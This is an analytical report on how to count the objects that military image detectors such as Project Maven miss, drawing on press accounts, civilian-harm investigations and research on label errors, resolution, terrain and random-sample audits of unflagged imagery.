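Manson's account of the first deployment is much less favorable. According to Kraus, the special operators who received Maven's software in Somalia in 2017 found it useless and disconnected it. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said this was because the software processed each frame of video separately, so boxes flickered on and off, and because it marked so many things that it distracted the analysts. Government Executive placed the first deployment in the Middle East, but Floyd said that the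 first algorithm went to Africa Command and, like Shanahan, mentioned six rounds of retraining, so the 80 percent figure may well describe the same software that the operators disconnected.

The flicker also makes any percentage ambiguous, because counting frames and counting people can give very different recall figures for the same video. If frames were independent, a detector with a one-in-ten chance of marking a person in a single frame would mark that person at least once in 96 percent of one-second clips at 30 frames a second. Neighbouring frames look alike, so they aren't independent, but the two recall figures can still differ widely.

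### Counts of wrong detections

Two of Manson's figures are clearly about false alarms. Kraus reports from the book that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, a precision below 50 percent. *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), another review of the book, reports that the algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia and, a year later in Afghanistan, trees as people and rocks as buildings. A detector this imprecise could have missed almost none of the people in the video or almost all of them.

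The same review reports that Maven, long after its deployment in Ukraine, still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. That is five times the density the whale researchers aimed for, and half the maximum the paraglider researchers thought people could reasonably check. An area of 1,000 square kilometres would contain 10,000 incorrect detections, which would take ten hours to dismiss at the Army's target rate of 1,000 decisions an hour.

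This figure isn't enough to calculate even precision, because it leaves out the correct detections. If Maven correctly marked one vehicle per square kilometre, its precision was 9 percent. If it marked one per ten square kilometres, its precision was 1 percent. A high density of false alarms also doesn't mean that the detector missed a lot, since the false alarms may have come from a low threshold that raised recall.

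### Maven against human analysts

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, compares Maven with human analysts. In tests, Maven successfully identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. According to the summary, the training data came largely from deserts and the success rate drops elsewhere, but it gives no figure for the drop.

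If the testers labelled every object in a set of scenes and counted how many Maven and the analysts each found, Maven missed 40 of every 100 objects and the analysts missed 16. But the testers may instead have shown both the same cropped pictures and asked what each picture contained. Someone who correctly names 84 percent of tanks in close-up pictures may find far fewer in a scene 20 kilometres wide, and so may a detector.

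Having a score for the analysts at all was an advance. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team had struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it had no baseline for people. The team objected that comparing software with analysts was unfair, since software could search far more territory than people and then pass what it found to an analyst to check.

A detector that scores lower than analysts in tests may still find more objects overall, because it can run on all the video. In The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), Manson says that the military sometimes analysed as little as 4 percent of the drone video it collected. Suppose that objects were spread evenly through the video, and that the test scores of 84 percent for analysts and 60 percent for the detector both measure recall, the share of objects found. Analysts who watched 4 percent of the video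 would then find about 3.4 percent of all the objects, while a detector that ran on everything would find 60 percent. The real gap is probably smaller, because analysts choose to watch the video most likely to matter.

When analysts have time to search the imagery, the same two scores imply that they will find fewer objects through accept-or-reject review. They can find at most 60 of every 100 objects if they only check Maven's boxes, compared with 84 if they search by themselves. If they search the whole scene and also check the boxes, they should find at least 84, provided that the boxes don't distract them.

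### Unfamiliar ground

Success rates fell when the military moved detectors to new places. *The AI that transformed American warfare* reports 70 percent in Afghanistan and 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson gave The Wire China a similar figure for the Philippines, "30 percent accuracy or lower", and said the algorithms "couldn't recognize anything" there.

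Her description of Ukraine is the closest thing to a published figure on misses. When Russia invaded in 2022, Maven's algorithms failed to recognise tanks and had trouble with any object in snow. They also couldn't distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing strike damage. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. If these scores were recall, the detectors missed 70 to 90 percent of objects. But the scores may have been a combined measure, such as the average precision that researchers use for public datasets, which false alarms also lower.

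The Ukrainian failure came to light because people knew what the algorithms should have found. Russian tanks stood in a long line on the road to Kyiv, so a detector that drew few boxes there was obviously not working. According to Bateman and Manson, the military collected satellite images of that column and had its contractors retrain the algorithms, in some cases overnight. Scores then began to recover. Retraining on those images probably helped most with other tanks in the open. It may have done less for tanks under trees, where misses would also have been harder to notice.

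The work needed to adapt a detector also affects how long such a gap lasts. *The AI that transformed American warfare* reports that training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021 and 2022, Maven's team cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. The team presumably had some way to compare the algorithms, so the Pentagon probably holds many more test scores than it has released.

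The most recent account of accuracy concerns ships. In 2023 the military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train detectors on them. It has since shown General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an algorithm that recognises a Chinese destroyer. Manson gave no percentage for accuracy, but told The Wire China that it "is not where anyone would want it to be". On a drone boat with a single camera, a drop of spray could make the software lose track of a ship.

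### Confident mistakes and adjustable thresholds

An Air Force test shows that a detector's confidence can stay high when its accuracy falls. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports 2021 remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The experimental program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence indicated 90 percent accuracy. He blamed the training data.

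Simpson did not explain what he meant by "accurate". If he meant recall, the program missed three of every four missiles. If he meant precision, three of every four boxes it drew were wrong, and the number of missed missiles is unknown. The change of sensor altered both the viewing angle and the number of missiles, so the test can't show which one lowered the accuracy.

The gap between 25 and 90 percent matters for estimating misses from scores. An engineer can add up the scores of all the candidates below the threshold to get the expected number of real objects discarded, but only if the scores are accurate probabilities for the imagery at hand, so that about 20 percent of candidates scored 0.2 are real. In Simpson's test, the scores were badly wrong after a change of angle, and an engineer could not have detected the error from the scores alone.

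Users of Maven could set the confidence threshold themselves. In his 2018 remarks, Floyd said that some operators might want to see only detections with a confidence of 80 percent or more, while others might lower it to 20 percent to get hits that a person wouldn't normally see. Two units with the same software could therefore have very different recall. None of the published figures for Maven comes with the threshold used to produce it.

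Floyd also said that operators should be able to choose the algorithm for their mission, since one tailored to one part of the world would not be perfect for another. This choice adds another way to miss objects, because an operator with good algorithms for snow and desert can still pick the wrong one. Neither algorithm's test score would include that mistake.

### The newest figures measure speed

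Recent public claims about Maven mostly concern how fast people can work with it. CSIS reports that the United States used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. The Verge reports that an official told Manson that adding large language models could raise the total to 5,000 targets a day.

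CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It gives figures for speed but none for rigour or judgement. A count of targets, like a count of accepted boxes, doesn't show how many objects were missed. On its busiest day in 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine, according to Kraus. Nobody has published the total amount of Russian equipment in the imagery, so those targets could have been most of it or a small part.

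Official evaluations are a better source of measured recall than interviews. Those worth checking are from the Pentagon's operational test office, the Defense Department's inspector general, NGA and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Neither CSIS nor the press accounts of Maven cite a recall figure from any of these bodies. CSIS does cite an April 2025 GAO report on the wider effort to link the armed forces' command systems, of which Maven is now a core part. GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide that effort and had yet to specify concrete goals and track progress towards them.

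### Objects that people missed and Maven detected

Although figures on the detector's misses are scarce, several accounts describe the software marking something that people had overlooked. Floyd said in 2018 that this had happened "a couple of times" on deployment. He gave no details, but Manson has since described specific cases.

The first was in Somalia, after the analysts had stopped using the software. Maven's team sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the software. They debated, for example, whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Then, during the live raid mentioned earlier, the algorithm marked the person in the bushes. Manson told Hendrix that even the person whose job was to promote Maven had thought it would never work. She also said the software remained "extremely shonky"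 for years afterwards.

*The AI that transformed American warfare* describes a drone strike that American forces were about to launch when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the military later ran Maven on the same video, Maven detected him in less than a second.

The replay is good evidence that the software could find that shepherd, but weak evidence that it finds people faster in general. The military replayed the video because an analyst had been slow, and testing only on videos in which people did badly favors the software. A fair test would also include videos in which an analyst found someone at once, because those could reveal people the software misses.

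The third case ended in deaths. Shabibi (2026) describes it in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. The Intercept published the same investigation under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was directed at the compound, and the people watching missed a vehicle about 300 metres away. Maven detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack.

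The survivor, a man named Barakat, said the three people in the vehicle were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed his two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, blew off his right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the US broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only seven years later, in Manson's book.

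The detection at Barisha was correct by the usual definitions, because the software marked a vehicle that was there. In a test, it would count as a true positive and raise recall for vehicles. The fatal question in the raid was who was in the vehicle, which recall for vehicles does not measure. People who cite the case as proof that Maven finds what humans miss are right about the detection, but if Barakat's account is true, the three men would have been safer if the software had also missed them.

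### Why the opposite case is so hard to find

None of these accounts contains the opposite case, in which the detector skipped a particular launcher or person that somebody later found. Such cases must exist, because a detector that scored 60 percent in tests and 30 percent or less in new terrain must have skipped many objects.

Secrecy is one explanation. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests since shortly after the Google protests of 2018, and that its budget is classified. Probasco left out the platform's details because it was still in operational use. An enemy who learned which vehicles the detector misses would know how to hide the others. Manson told Bateman that she wrote the book because the public debate needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it isn't.

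However, several embarrassing failures have become public despite the secrecy, some of them disclosed by Maven's own staff. Detectors labelled clouds as school buses and palm trees as people, and lost tanks in the snow. People could report these failures because they noticed them. When a detector misses one launcher in a wood, nobody knows there is a miss to report or conceal.

The software's successes are visible because people check what it marks. At Barisha and in the raid in Somalia, people looked where the software had drawn a box and realised they had missed something. To find something the software had missed, an analyst would have to search the unmarked part of the picture. In the early days, analysts watched the whole video and probably noticed unmarked people quite often, but few would have thought this worth reporting because spotting people was their job. In accept-or-reject review,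 analysts check only what the software has flagged, so they no longer have the chance to notice people it missed.

Incentives also favor reporting successes over misses. Many of the reported successes come from people who built or promoted Maven, and no one with comparable access has the same motive to collect examples of the launchers it missed. Kraus describes one team member who argued that ten Afghan civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul, in which Maven played no part, would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. No test supports this claim about what a detector would have found.

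Secrecy is a plausible reason why the public has seen so few test results, because the scores for Ukraine and the comparison with army analysts suggest that testers have scored detectors against known answers. The workflow, in which analysts review only what the detector has flagged, probably better explains why nobody has listed the individual objects missed in daily use. An auditor with a security clearance could therefore see existing test results but would still have no list of missed objects.

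### Civilian deaths after Maven arrived in Somalia

Shabibi's investigation also asks whether Maven made strikes more or less harmful. Its data come from Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures for the two years on either side of Maven's introduction in December 2017:

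| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from a 2.4-fold increase in strikes. Minimum deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The investigation found no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

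We also can't tell from the figures whether Maven caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", so strikes there no longer had to meet a standard of near certainty. The operators disconnected Maven's software at first, so it can't have influenced every strike in the second period. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

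Even a list of the strikes that used Maven would not be enough to count the misses. A detector can contribute to civilian deaths by failing to mark a bystander near the target, which is a miss, but also by marking a civilian vehicle that nobody would otherwise have noticed or by allowing more strikes. To separate these causes, investigators would need the video from each strike and the boxes on the screen at the time, and they would have to search the video carefully for people who had no box.

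### The school strike in Iran

The February 2026 strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab is not a case of a missed object, because an intelligence analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says the strike killed an estimated 120 children and relays a Los Angeles Times report on the causes. The United States had classified the building as a naval facility, but it had since become an elementary school. The analyst flagged the changes in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database from which the military develops its targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

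This building was already in the database, so no detector had to find it, but the record of its use was wrong. The Verge notes that the school was listed online and that its playgrounds were visible on satellite images, so a fresh review of the imagery might have caught the mistake. Jack Shanahan, the general who oversaw Maven's first deployment, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

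An office that reviews detections could lose information in the same way. If the review screen offers only "accept" and "reject", an analyst who notices a launcher the detector did not flag cannot record it there. If the analyst writes it in a separate log that nobody compares with the detector's output, commanders may hear about the launcher, but the people who measure the detector will not count it as a miss.

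## Defining a missed object before counting

A detector's recall depends on what the auditor counts as an object and what counts as finding it. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to find two types of landmine in pictures of harmless stand-ins on open ground, then scored the same detections against the original and revised reference labels for those pictures. Five versions of one detector averaged a mean average precision (mAP) of 87.5 percent against the revised labels and 43.0 percent against the original ones.

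In the original labels, many visible mines were missing, others had loose boxes, and half-hidden mines were labelled inconsistently. An auditor who decides how to handle these cases only after seeing the results can largely choose the score, so the definition of a missed object has to be written down before counting starts.

### On the ground or in the image

A launcher inside a barn doesn't appear in an overhead image, so no detector that works on photographs could find it. Suppose an area holds 100 launchers, 40 of them are visible from above, and the detector flags 30 of those. Its recall is 75 percent of the visible launchers and 30 percent of all those present. An office comparing two detectors needs the first figure, while a commander who wants to know whether the area is clear needs the second. Only the ten visible launchers that the detector didn't flag are missed objects in the usual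 sense. The 60 hidden launchers are a separate loss, because a better detector couldn't find them and people can't count them from the image alone.

The definition also needs a rule for when an object counts as visible. Lekhak and colleagues labelled a mine if they could see enough of it to identify its type, and they drew the box around only the visible part. They checked neighbouring frames in doubtful cases, but left a mine unlabelled in any frame where it was fully hidden.

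Counting partly visible objects can change recall noticeably. In *AeroBelief*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on drone photographs to look for eight particular targets, such as a farm machine. The detector marked the target in 58 of the 81 photographs that showed all of it, but in only 3 of the 11 that showed only part of it. Recall was therefore 72 percent for fully visible targets and 66 percent with partly visible ones included.

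Bad weather can hide objects from the people who make the reference labels as well as from the detector. Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment*, sent drones to look for 78 volunteers on a Croatian mountain in October 2024. The day turned foggy, and one camera's pictures were so poor that people were almost impossible to find even by hand. A volunteer whom the labellers couldn't see is not in the reference labels and can't count as missed, so recall on that flight probably overstates the share of people found.

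### Which objects count

The smallest size that counts may matter more than any other choice. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, looked for unlabelled pedestrians in 1,497 street photographs from the KITTI dataset, which had 896 labelled ones. The number they found depended on the rules:

| Pedestrians that count | Missing from the original labels |
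|---|---|
| Any size, at least 50% likely to be a pedestrian | 683 |
| Also at least 25 pixels tall | 454 |
| Also outside areas marked "don't care" | 228 |
| At least 40 pixels tall and 80% likely, outside those areas | 42 |

These are gaps in labels, but the same rules would change a count of a detector's misses. Detectors tend to miss small and doubtful objects, so leaving them out usually raises recall.

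For overhead imagery, the minimum object size should be set in metres. A seven-metre truck spans 28 pixels at 25 centimetres per pixel, but only 23 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel. A 25-pixel minimum would exclude the truck from the count in the coarser image, where the detector is more likely to miss it. The auditor must also decide whether to count wrecks, decoys and trailers.

### What counts as a match

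Testers usually compare a detector's box with the reference box by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common requirement is at least 0.5, which is harder to meet for small objects because the same error in position lowers their score more. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels is three pixels off both horizontally and vertically, the score is 0.89. If a box of 10 by 10 pixels is off by the same amount, the score is 0.32, and testers would count a missed object and a false alarm even though an analyst would see a truck with its box slightly out of place.

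Li and colleagues compared two rules on the 18 photographs that confirmed their targets. The centre of the detector's box lay inside the reference box in all 18, but the overlap reached 0.5 in only 11. The centre rule is usually good enough for accept-or-reject review, because the analyst will see the object even when the overlap is below 0.5. It would be too loose for aiming a weapon at the box's coordinates. Under either rule, each box should match at most one object. Otherwise a single box around a row of five trucks could count as five finds.

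A detector can also find an object and give it the wrong name. The original landmine labels had the codes for the two mine types swapped in the pictures from the United States, so a correctly named mine counted as an error. The detectors trained on those labels averaged 10.1 percent on the American pictures, and 35.0 percent after Lekhak and colleagues swapped the codes back and rescored the same detections.

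It is best to record each object as found and named correctly, found but misnamed, or not found. Whether a misnamed object counts as missed depends on which detections the analyst sees. An analyst who has asked to see only launchers will never see a launcher labelled "truck", but an analyst who reviews every vehicle can correct the label.

### One frame in a hundred

When a detector's boxes flicker in video, as Maven's did, recall depends on whether the auditor counts frames or objects. If the detector marks a launcher in only one of the hundred frames that show it, recall is 1 percent by frame and 100 percent by object. That one frame may be enough if the software saves every detection to a review queue, but a box that appears for a thirtieth of a second is useless to analysts watching live.

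Li and colleagues counted a target as found if the detector marked it twice within 30 seconds. By that rule the detector found all eight targets, although it marked them in only 66 percent of the photographs that showed them. The test was lenient because the example pictures of the targets given to the detector came from the same flights. When the researchers used example pictures from earlier flights for two of the targets, the detector found only one of the two.

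Analysts may also find an object too late. Eleven minutes into the recordings, the researchers' main method had confirmed five of the eight targets. When targets are time-sensitive, a count of missed objects therefore needs a deadline.

Counting objects instead of frames also requires telling the objects apart. Dumenčić and colleagues asked their volunteers to write down their jacket colours for this purpose, but some forgot and others took their jackets off. Several flights produced pictures too coarse or blurred to identify anyone. The researchers could track the number of different people found for only one of the five flights.

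A usable definition might read: "A launcher counts if it is at least eight metres long and a trained analyst could identify it from the image alone. The detector has found it if the centre of a box with any vehicle label falls on it in at least two frames within 30 seconds." Another auditor could apply this to the same video and get nearly the same count.

### Where objects drop out

Even with a good definition, recall covers only part of the path from the ground to an analyst's report. An object can drop out at five stages, and each leaves its evidence in a different record:

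| What happens | Example | Record that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor images the object | It is under cloud or outside the frame | A map of the imagery collected, compared with the area of interest |
| Nobody runs the detector on the image | The image is stuck in a backlog | The list of images received, compared with the detector's processing log |
| The object scores below the threshold | A truck is small and blurred | Saved scores and places of discarded candidates, which people then check |
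| A later filter removes the box | The truck is in an area someone has masked out | The detector's output before and after the filter |
| An analyst rejects the box | A launcher looks like a lorry | A second review of rejected boxes |

The third record leaves out objects for which the network proposed no candidate, and only a search of unflagged imagery can reveal those.

Suppose the detector flags 70 percent of the visible launchers and analysts accept 95 percent of the real launchers they are shown:

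0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665

Of 1,000 visible launchers, the detector misses 300 and the analysts wrongly reject 35, leaving 665 correctly identified. If the detector instead flagged 95 percent of the launchers and the analysts accepted 70 percent of those, the total would still be 665, but the remedy would be different. An office in the first case needs a better detector or a lower threshold. An office in the second should find out why its analysts are rejecting real launchers, and may need to give them more time or show them more of the surrounding ground.

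The analysts' 95 percent is a share of real launchers, so an office can't substitute its acceptance rate, which is a share of all boxes. In the earlier tile example, analysts accepted 78 percent of the boxes but 100 percent of the real vehicles. Each percentage must also be a share of the objects that passed the previous stage. If the 95 percent comes from a training exercise with clear pictures, the product of the percentages will be too high.

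More objects can be lost before detection than the detector itself misses. Li and colleagues replayed the same drone photographs through the same detector, changing only the rule for choosing which photographs to process. When the software ran the detector on every photograph until a target was confirmed, it found all eight targets. When it chose photographs at a fixed interval, it found four, and the detector's recall on the photographs it processed would not have reflected the four lost targets. Better selection helped more than extra processing. Their own method found all eight targets with 422 photographs, while the fixed interval used 603.

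### Why one overall figure misleads

Suppose a test set contains 950 trucks and 50 launchers, and a detector finds 684 of the trucks and 16 of the launchers. Its recall is 72 percent for trucks and 32 percent for launchers, but its overall recall is 70 percent because trucks make up 95 percent of the objects. In an area with equal numbers of each, the same recall for each class would give an overall recall of 52 percent. An auditor therefore needs a separate recall figure for each important class, and enough examples of each to make that figure meaningful.

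Image resolution can matter as much as class. Dumenčić and colleagues measured recall by how much ground each pixel covered, first on preliminary flights in July 2024 with about 28 people and then in the October search:

| Ground per pixel | July flights | October search, by mission |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.0 cm | 95% | no result |
| 1.5–2.0 cm | 96% | 71%, 51%, 67% |
| 2.0–2.5 cm | 95% | 68%, 37%, 38% |
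| 3.0–3.5 cm | 88% | 37% (first mission only) |
| 4.5–5.0 cm | 72% | no result |
| 5.5–6.0 cm | 62% | no result |
| 6.0–6.5 cm | 14% | no result |

A person's shoulders are about half a metre wide, which is around 67 pixels in the finest July pictures and 8 in the coarsest. Recall changed little until each pixel covered about 2.5 centimetres, then declined over the next few resolutions and collapsed between the two coarsest. Recall measured at one resolution therefore does not reliably predict recall at a coarser one.

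At 1.5 to 2.0 centimetres per pixel, recall was 96 percent in July and between 51 and 71 percent in October, so resolution doesn't explain the drop. The third mission had only seven labelled sightings, so its figures mean little, but the detector also did much worse on the other two than it had in July. The researchers had trained it on the July pictures, in which most people walked in groups along the same path. In October people were scattered over three zones, two of the three cameras were new to the detector, and there was fog, whose effect nobody measured separately. The July table would have been a bad forecast for the October search, even though the same team tested the same detector on the same mountain.

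Vision-language models, general AI models that can answer written requests about pictures, also miss small objects. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) traces the misses to two causes. The first is that the model divides a picture into squares called tokens and accepts a limited number of them, so large pictures have to be shrunk. On one engineering drawing, 74-pixel symbols shrank to 13 pixels, or 40 percent of the width of a token. The second is that the model has too much to search and report in one request. When the researchers packed eight pieces of a drawing into one request without shrinking them further, GPT-5.6's recall fell from 77 to 47 percent.

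Newer models do better, but their results still depend heavily on the type of picture. When each picture was sent whole, GPT-6.1 found 97 percent of the symbols on architectural drawings and 63 percent on sets of floor plans. Claude Opus 5.5 found 83 and 51 percent, and Gemini 4 found 85 and 50 percent. Splitting the architectural drawings into overlapping pieces raised Gemini 4's figure to 98 percent. Splitting made no clear difference to GPT-6.1's results on either type.

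Splitting has a minimum cost, which Shi and colleagues derive:

tokens ≥ (area of the picture / area of the object) × *S*²

Here *S* is the width of the object in tokens, and they recommend at least 1.5. They tested no satellite scenes, but the formula applies to any picture. For trucks of 7 by 3.5 metres in a scene 10 kilometres square, it gives about 9.2 million tokens, or more than 1,100 views at the limit of 8,192 tokens per view that they set for GPT-6.1. If an analyst sent the whole scene as one picture within that limit, each truck would be about 4 percent of a token wide, so an answer of "no trucks found" would be worthless.

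Terrain has a large effect too. Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 detectors on pictures from Italy and tested them on pictures from both Italy and the United States. Every detector did worse on the American pictures, which also differed in viewing angle, distance and the look of the mines. The best detector in Italy scored 90.8 percent there, but most detectors of its family scored below about 53 percent on the American pictures. Another detector fell only from 88.0 to 79.9 percent, so someone choosing by the Italian results would have picked the wrong one. Even this detector, which had the highest recall of all 35 on the American pictures, found only 67.5 percent of the visible mines and missed about a third.

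Lekhak and colleagues also cite an earlier drone study of one of these mine types, in which accuracy fell from 99.3 percent on partly familiar pictures to 71.5 percent on entirely new ones. Accuracy also fell when soil or plants covered part of the mine. These results, like the Air Force's missile test under a changed viewing angle, are a reason to report recall separately for each combination of class, resolution and terrain that matters to the user.

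### The reference labels are incomplete too

All these figures depend on the reference labels being correct, but people overlook objects when they label images. Lekhak and colleagues scored the original Italian landmine labels against the revised ones, as if a detector had produced the originals. The original labels had a recall of 51.1 percent and a precision of 62.1 percent. Some of the disagreement comes from loose boxes that failed the overlap rule, and some from labels that began several frames after a mine came into view.

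People and detectors tend to overlook the same small and half-hidden objects, so recall measured against incomplete labels can be too high. Suppose an area has 1,000 vehicles and the labels include 900 of them. If the detector finds 720 of the labelled vehicles and 20 of the other 100, its measured recall is 80 percent but its true recall is 74 percent. If the labellers had overlooked vehicles at random, the measured recall would be about right.

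The audit of KITTI's pedestrian labels combined two methods to find people the labels had missed. One group drew boxes directly around unmarked humans in the photographs. Another group first placed a point on each one and then drew boxes around the points. The first method produced 2,833 boxes and the second 2,099. Together they produced 3,078 after the researchers removed duplicates, so neither was complete by itself. Eleven people then judged whether each box contained a real human, and eleven judged what the person was doing. More people reviewed the disputed boxes. The researchers used the answers to calculate the probability that each box contained a pedestrian, which let them count with and without doubtful cases.

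This took nearly four minutes of labour per box. After checking 200 of the photographs, the researchers estimated that about 0.5 percent of pedestrians were still missing. A less laborious version, in which eleven people answered only "Is it a pedestrian?", introduced several hundred new errors.

The researchers also tested the shortcut described earlier, in which people check only the boxes a detector proposes. The photographs contained 330 known errors of at least 25 pixels, either missing pedestrians or badly placed boxes. Checking one detector's boxes could reveal at most 186 of these errors, and checking the other's at most 260. When errors of any size were counted, up to 66 percent went unfound, mainly because the detectors had proposed no box there. An imagery office that completes its reference labels with detectors alone will also miss objects that the detectors don't flag, so people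 need to search at least some of the tiles in full.

Full searches also miss objects. In their later relabelling of four datasets, Penquitt and colleagues showed each photograph to people three times, with the earlier marks visible, and asked them to add whatever was missing. Experts then checked the results and found that the new labels still lacked from 3.8 percent of visible objects (in the Cityscapes street scenes) to 11.6 percent (in KITTI). The new labels were far more complete than the originals, but a detector with a measured recall of 95 percent against labels like these could easily have a true recall below 90 percent.

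Agreement between labellers can make the labels look better than they are. Two rounds of review of Li and colleagues' photographs matched on 218 of 226 judgements (96 percent). They matched on all 159 judgements about randomly chosen photographs without the target, but on 54 of 62 (87 percent) about photographs thought to show it. Most military imagery is empty, so an auditor should ask for the agreement rate on the tiles where at least one labeller marked an object.

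## Sampling the imagery the detector left unflagged

An auditor can't calculate a detector's recall from a review log. The most direct remedy is to have people search every tile in a random sample of those the detector left unflagged. The number of missed objects they find gives an estimate for all the unflagged tiles, and the auditor can also calculate the estimate's likely error.

### How to run the audit

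The auditor first freezes the detector's model version, its score threshold and any filters that remove boxes before review. If somebody changes the threshold halfway through, the audit mixes results from two different detectors and doesn't accurately describe either one.

The threshold also has to stay fixed once results come in. An office that wants a certain recall may be tempted to lower the threshold until the detector finds enough of the objects in the audit sample. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) analyses the same practice among legal teams, who search large collections for relevant documents and stop as soon as recall on a test sample reaches their target. It proves that true recall is then, on average, below the target. In its simplest example, a team with a target of 50 percent stops at an average recall of about 45 percent when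 the sample contains ten relevant documents and 49.5 percent when it contains 100, so the bias is serious mainly for small samples. An office can avoid it by choosing the threshold on one sample and measuring recall on a fresh one.

The next step is to list every tile the detector processed in the period under audit. This list has to come from the processing log, not the database of detections, and should include any masked tiles. Otherwise the audit will miss the launcher in the masked scrapyard, as the analysts did.

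A computer then draws a random sample from the unflagged tiles on the list, giving each the same chance of being chosen. The auditor records the settings of the draw so that somebody else can repeat it. The auditor also doesn't let anyone replace a dull tile with a more interesting one. If a tile is too cloudy to search, the auditor reports it as unsearchable instead of counting it as empty.

Drawing a sample at random is better than letting software choose a "representative" one by appearance. Anirudh and Turaga (2014), in *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector*, estimated how many pedestrians several detectors missed in photographs. They report that grouping image patches by visual features and picking from each group severely underestimated the number missed. A detector misses a pedestrian partly because the patch resembles background, so grouping by similar features is likely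 to put that patch with the background too.

People then search the sampled tiles without knowing why they received them. A searcher who knows that the detector found nothing will expect to find nothing. The auditor can prevent this by mixing in flagged tiles with their boxes removed. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, compare searchers who know the earlier result to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but could answer only when the questioner knew the answer. They argue that nobody can bound the error in a recall estimate based on such searches. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) treats independent judgement as necessary for any valid recall estimate.

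### Ten thousand tiles

This example uses the same invented area of 10,000 tiles, but a tile can now hold several vehicles. The detector draws 900 boxes, 700 of them on real vehicles. Some boxes share a tile, so they fall in only 600 tiles, and the other 9,400 are unflagged.

People search the 600 flagged tiles in full, including the ground outside the boxes, and find 60 more vehicles. They also search 500 of the unflagged tiles and find 13 vehicles:

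| | Tiles | Tiles searched | Vehicles detected | Missed vehicles found | Missed vehicles, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 600 | 700 | 60 | 60 |
| Unflagged | 9,400 | 500 | 0 | 13 | 244 |

The last figure comes from scaling up the sample:

13 / 500 × 9,400 = 244

recall = 700 / (700 + 60 + 244) = 70%

An auditor who left out the 60 vehicles in the flagged tiles would calculate 700 / 944, or 74 percent.

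Another random draw of 500 tiles would probably have contained a different number of vehicles. Using the standard 95 percent range for independent events, a count of 13 is compatible with a long-run average of about 7 to 22. Scaled up, that range gives 130 to 418 missed vehicles in the unflagged tiles and a recall of 59 to 79 percent. The auditor should report the recall range along with the 70 percent. If the office requires a recall of 75 percent, this sample isn't enough to determine whether the detector meets it.

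Quadrupling the sample only halves the width of the range. If people searched 2,000 unflagged tiles instead of 500 and found 52 vehicles, the estimate would still be 244, and the range for recall would be about 65 to 74 percent. At GATR's tile size, 500 tiles cover 1,125 square kilometres. One person would need about 37 hours to search them at the speed estimated for a manual whale search, and probably longer on land, which has far more clutter than open sea.

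The range accounts only for sampling error, not for vehicles that the searchers themselves overlooked, which would make the true recall lower.

### When vehicles cluster

The range from 59 to 79 percent also assumes that the vehicles are spread independently over the tiles, but vehicles tend to be parked together. If the 13 vehicles came from only four tiles, which held seven, three, two and one, the estimate would still be 244. But more than half of it would depend on one tile that happened to be in the sample.

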